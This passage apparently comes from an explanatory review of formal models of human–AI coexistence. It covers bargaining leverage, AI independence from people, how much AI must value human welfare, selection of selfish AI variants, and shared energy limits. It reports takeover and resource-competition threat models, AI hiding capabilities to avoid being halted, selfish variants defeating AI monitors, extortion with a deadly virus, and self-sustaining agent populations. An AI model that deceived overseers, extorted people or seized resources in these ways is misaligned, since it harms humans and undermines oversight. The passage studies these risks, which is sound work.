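If AI cannot restore itself, it cannot drive the human population to zero in this model. As the human population shrinks, fewer people remain to restore AI, so each shock destroys more of it. AI then becomes scarce relative to people and does them less harm, so their numbers can recover. In one simulation the two populations went through this cycle, much like the predators and prey that Bengio and his co-authors considered and set aside.

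This protects people from extinction better than from disaster, because the result still allows the human population to fall very low before it recovers. A real population that small could die out by chance. The protection also depends on AI needing many people. If a hundred thousand technicians could maintain every data centre and power station, AI would lose little if everyone else disappeared.

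### What AI could do without people

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) models people and AI by dividing one unit of resources between them. Most of the model leaves out shocks and reproduction. AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without human labour, institutions and infrastructure, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

People who hold a share x of the resources get a payoff of 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive the resources are for them. Before AI, people hold all the resources and s is 1, so their payoff is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If AI makes resources four times as productive, s is 4, and people need only a quarter of the resources to get the same payoff.

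Suppose that AI doesn't care about people, and that a quarter of the resources is enough to keep them supplying what it needs. If AI left them that quarter, it would produce 75% of its maximum output. If it took everything and did without them, it would produce a fraction θ of its maximum, where θ measures its independence from people. Exchange can therefore leave both sides better off only if θ is below 0.75. AI would gain by cooperating if θ were 0.6, but lose if it were 0.8.

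Under this condition, AI's choice depends on what share of its output would disappear if people stopped helping, not on its capability. Making AI a thousand times as productive multiplies its output by a thousand with or without people, so its choice stays the same.

Mohseni uses "leverage" to mean people's power to affect AI's choice. It comes from AI's need for what people supply and from people's ability to damage AI if talks break down. If AI were fully independent, people in this example would have to be able to destroy more than a quarter of its potential output. The same amount of damage would matter less as AI grew. Sabotage that destroyed a quarter of an AI economy would destroy 2.5% of one ten times as large.

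For most of the paper, Mohseni assumes that people cannot damage AI and that AI would have all the resources without a deal. His limit of 0.75 rests on both assumptions. But people currently own the power stations and chip factories. If they could still switch off all AI systems, his condition would allow a deal that left them better off than before AI at any level of independence. For people, keeping that ability therefore matters at least as much as staying useful. Under such a deal, AI might prefer a world without people, so Mohseni would not count the relationship as mutualism.

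### How a peaceful bargain can leave people worse off

People may not get a good deal even when one is possible. In bargaining theory, each side can insist only on what it would get if they failed to agree. For people, this could be much less than they had before AI, because AI might outbid them for land and energy once cooperation ended.

Suppose that resources are four times as productive in human hands, and that a breakdown would leave people with half their old payoff. If AI has nearly all the bargaining power, it needs to offer them only slightly more than that half. People would get about 9.5% of the resources, although they need 25% to be as well off as they were before AI. Both sides prefer this deal to a breakdown and nobody fights, but people are only about half as well off. This could happen even if AI depended on people completely.

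Mohseni also follows a hypothetical path on which AI gains independence and bargaining power together. Resources are three times as productive in human hands, so a good deal is possible until AI's independence reaches about 0.67. But if AI has no concern for people, its bargaining power pushes them below their old payoff when its independence is only about 0.34, long before AI can do without them.

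People might see this coming and stop AI development while their position was still strong. Both sides could lose out if continuing would have made everyone better off. AI could promise to share the gains later, but the promise would be hard to believe because AI would by then be able to break it. Stopping also requires knowing how capable AI has become. Mohseni shows that if people halted every AI they knew to be highly capable, even a well-meaning system could gain by hiding its abilities.

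Some people would lose leverage sooner than others. If several groups can supply what AI needs, they undercut one another, and each ends up with only what it would have had without a deal. In one example, an elite of 5% controls what AI depends on. The elite stays better off than before AI until AI's independence reaches about 0.92, even if AI gives its welfare no weight. At an independence of 0.5, everyone else is already better off than before AI only if AI gives their welfare considerable weight. Part of this gap comes from Mohseni's assumption that the majority also bargains from a weaker position, which is plausible because most people don't own assets such as chip factories.

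### How much AI would have to care

Once AI is fully independent and people can't damage it, they can match their old payoff only if AI values their welfare. In Mohseni's model, AI puts a weight α on people's payoff and 1 − α on its own output. If K is AI's output per unit of resources, α has to be at least:

0.25K/(0.25K + 0.63)

This is 28% when K is 1, 80% when K is 10 and 98% when K is 100. The exact percentages mean little, since they depend on the units for human welfare and AI output. But as AI becomes more productive, it gives up more by leaving people their quarter, so it has to care about them more to do so.

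This result holds only if AI always finds more resources worth having. An AI with a limited task, such as running a railway, might have little use for another million hectares. Mohseni compared the two cases across thousands of combinations of assumed values. When AI was highly independent and had a strong bargaining position, the median weight it had to put on people was 0.984 if its goals grew with its capability and 0.511 if they did not.

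Selection could also remove an AI system's concern for people. A system that leaves a quarter of its resources to people grows more slowly than a rival that keeps everything. Mohseni finds that the selfish variant spreads unless its expected penalty is at least as large as the share the caring one gives away. With a share of a quarter, if developers removed half the resources of every selfish variant they caught, they would have to catch at least half of those variants to stop the spread.

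Using AI to police other AI creates a tipping point, because selfish variants make poor monitors. Suppose that monitors would catch 90% of selfish variants if the whole population were caring, and that a variant that is caught again loses half its resources. Selfish variants then die out if they start below about 44% of the population and take over if they start above that. Mohseni therefore recommends using monitors from outside the population they watch.

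The two models, by Lo and Zhao and Mohseni, start from very different assumptions, but both find that people's position weakens as AI becomes more independent, and that AI's concern for people lasts only while rewards or penalties sustain it. This agreement is some evidence for the findings, but it may partly reflect a shared assumption that AI systems grow faster when they devote fewer resources to people.

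### Would an independent AI have any reason to harm people?

Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, expects AI's growing independence to have a more reassuring effect. He argues that as people lost influence, AI systems could harm them more easily but would have less reason to. He compares people in that future to today's hunter-gatherers, who rarely stand in the way of anyone else's goals and so give others no reason to work against them.

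Barnett would also give AI systems legal rights, such as the right to own property and make contracts. He imagines an AI of roughly human ability whose only goal is to make paperclips. With a right to trade, it could buy paperclips openly rather than steal them and risk being shut down, so it would do better by obeying the law.

The hunter-gatherer comparison is a better guide to conflict over threats than to conflict over resources. Farmers and herders took much of the land hunter-gatherers once used because they wanted it, and its occupants' weakness made it easier to take. Barnett considers a similar objection, that people kill wild animals as a by-product of clearing forests and building roads, but he doubts that AI would treat people this way.

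Mohseni accepts part of Barnett's argument. If AI can get everything it wants without taking what people have, then people lose nothing when cooperation ends, even though the relationship is no longer mutualism. The two disagree about whether AI would want the same land, energy and materials as people, which is again the question of niche overlap. An AI economy that ran on sunlight in space might not compete with people for these resources, but one that needed cheap electricity on Earth would.

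A commenter on Barnett's essay suggested that an AI system could extort people by agreeing not to release a deadly virus in return for a payment, then later demand a larger one. Both sides would prefer each deal to the virus. Barnett replied that extortion probably wouldn't leave people worse off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create so much wealth that people could still expect a comfortable retirement. But in Mohseni's model, greater wealth isn't enough, because how much of it people get depends on what they would have if they refused the deal. Barnett could still be right if property law survived, but his argument would then depend more on the law than on the wealth.

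Mohseni answers several other objections:

- **Unequal partners can last.** Cells have kept their mitochondria, the structures that supply much of their energy, for more than a billion years, and people keep farm animals. Mohseni replies that the weaker partner survives because the stronger one needs it or controls its reproduction. One single-celled organism, *Monocercomonoides*, lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do their essential work. The survival of cattle is poor reassurance, since people would be in the position of the cattle.
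- **People may become cheap to keep.** A much richer economy could support everyone with a tiny share of its resources. Mohseni agrees that this reduces how much AI must care, but says that a fully independent AI with no concern for people would still gain by taking that share. This is his weakest reply if AI's goals are limited. Even a slight concern for people might be enough if supporting them cost a millionth of AI's output.
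- **AI companies would compete to work with people.** Competition can raise what AI offers for human help, but never above what the help is worth to it. The same limit applies to work that people get through comparative advantage.
- **Laws could protect people.** Mohseni asks who would enforce them once people had no leverage. If the enforcer were another AI, people would depend on that AI's concern for them. This moves the problem without making it hopeless, because building one trustworthy enforcer may be easier than making every commercial system care about people.

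### What a shared limit on energy would change

In Lo and Zhao's model, the numbers of people and AI instances both grow without limit if AI provides enough help. The two populations never run out of land or compete for the same electricity, so the model leaves out the central process in the resource competition threat model. Mohseni divides a fixed stock of resources, but his main model has no growing populations.

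Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, models mutualism with limits on growth. He tried 1,225 starting combinations of AI development and governance. Of these, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI and 7.0% to a state in which neither side benefited much. Starting with highly developed AI usually led to domination. AI also dominated people when there was no governance, and excessive governance prevented this but also prevented most of the benefits. The 52.5% is unrelated to Lo and Zhao's 52%, and would change with a different range of starting points. The model limits the growth of people and AI separately, so growth in one never uses up a resource that the other needs.

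*Ecology of AI Agents* also leaves a shortage of machines out of its model. In one example, a group of 16 agents succeeds in 10% of its attempts to add new agents, but needs to succeed in 20% to replace its losses. Larger groups succeed slightly more often, and above about 463 agents the population grows without end. The paper notes that scarcity could reduce the number of agents that each success adds.

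Suppose this number falls in proportion to the machines already taken. With 20,000 usable machines, the threshold rises to about 570 agents, and a population above it levels off at about 4,800. With 10,000 machines, no population can sustain itself. A limit on resources can therefore prevent a takeoff as well as end one, which makes securing vulnerable machines more valuable than the original model implies.

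#### An illustration with people and AI

Suppose people and AI share a supply of 100 units of energy (all the numbers here are invented). People start out using 50 units and AI 10. When there is enough energy, the human population grows by 2% per human generation and the AI population by 10%. The 2% already includes the effect of everything AI does for people, so the human population would grow forever in a model without limits. When total energy use exceeds 100 units, both populations shrink by the same proportion until it is back to 100.

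| Human generation | People, no limit | AI, no limit | People, shared limit | AI, shared limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| 13 | 65 | 35 | 65 | 35 |
| 30 | 91 | 174 | 34 | 66 |
| 50 | 135 | 1,174 | 10 | 90 |
| 100 | 362 | about 138,000 | 0.3 | 99.7 |

For the first 13 generations, the energy limit makes no difference and people seem to be doing well. Their numbers then fall, although AI is no more hostile or less helpful than before. Under the limit, it is not enough for people to keep growing, because they lose energy to AI unless they grow as fast as it does. The share of AI that Lo and Zhao calculate must be aligned could therefore be much too low if energy ran short.

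A limit could also help people if part of the supply were reserved for them. If the law set aside 50 units, AI could never use more than the other 50. In Lo and Zhao's model, a cap on AI's size relative to the human population would also limit people's exposure to it. Suppose the benefit b and the harm d are both 1, the human population would grow at a rate of 0.2 without AI, and exposure is 0.5 when the populations are equal and approaches 1 as AI vastly outnumbers people. The aligned share they need is 0.40 if AI can expand without limit, but only 0.30 if it can never outnumber them.

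Expanding the energy supply would delay or prevent the shortage, depending on how fast the supply grew. If the supply in the table grew by 5% per generation, the shortage would begin in generation 47 instead of generation 14. If it grew by 10%, as fast as AI, there would be no shortage.
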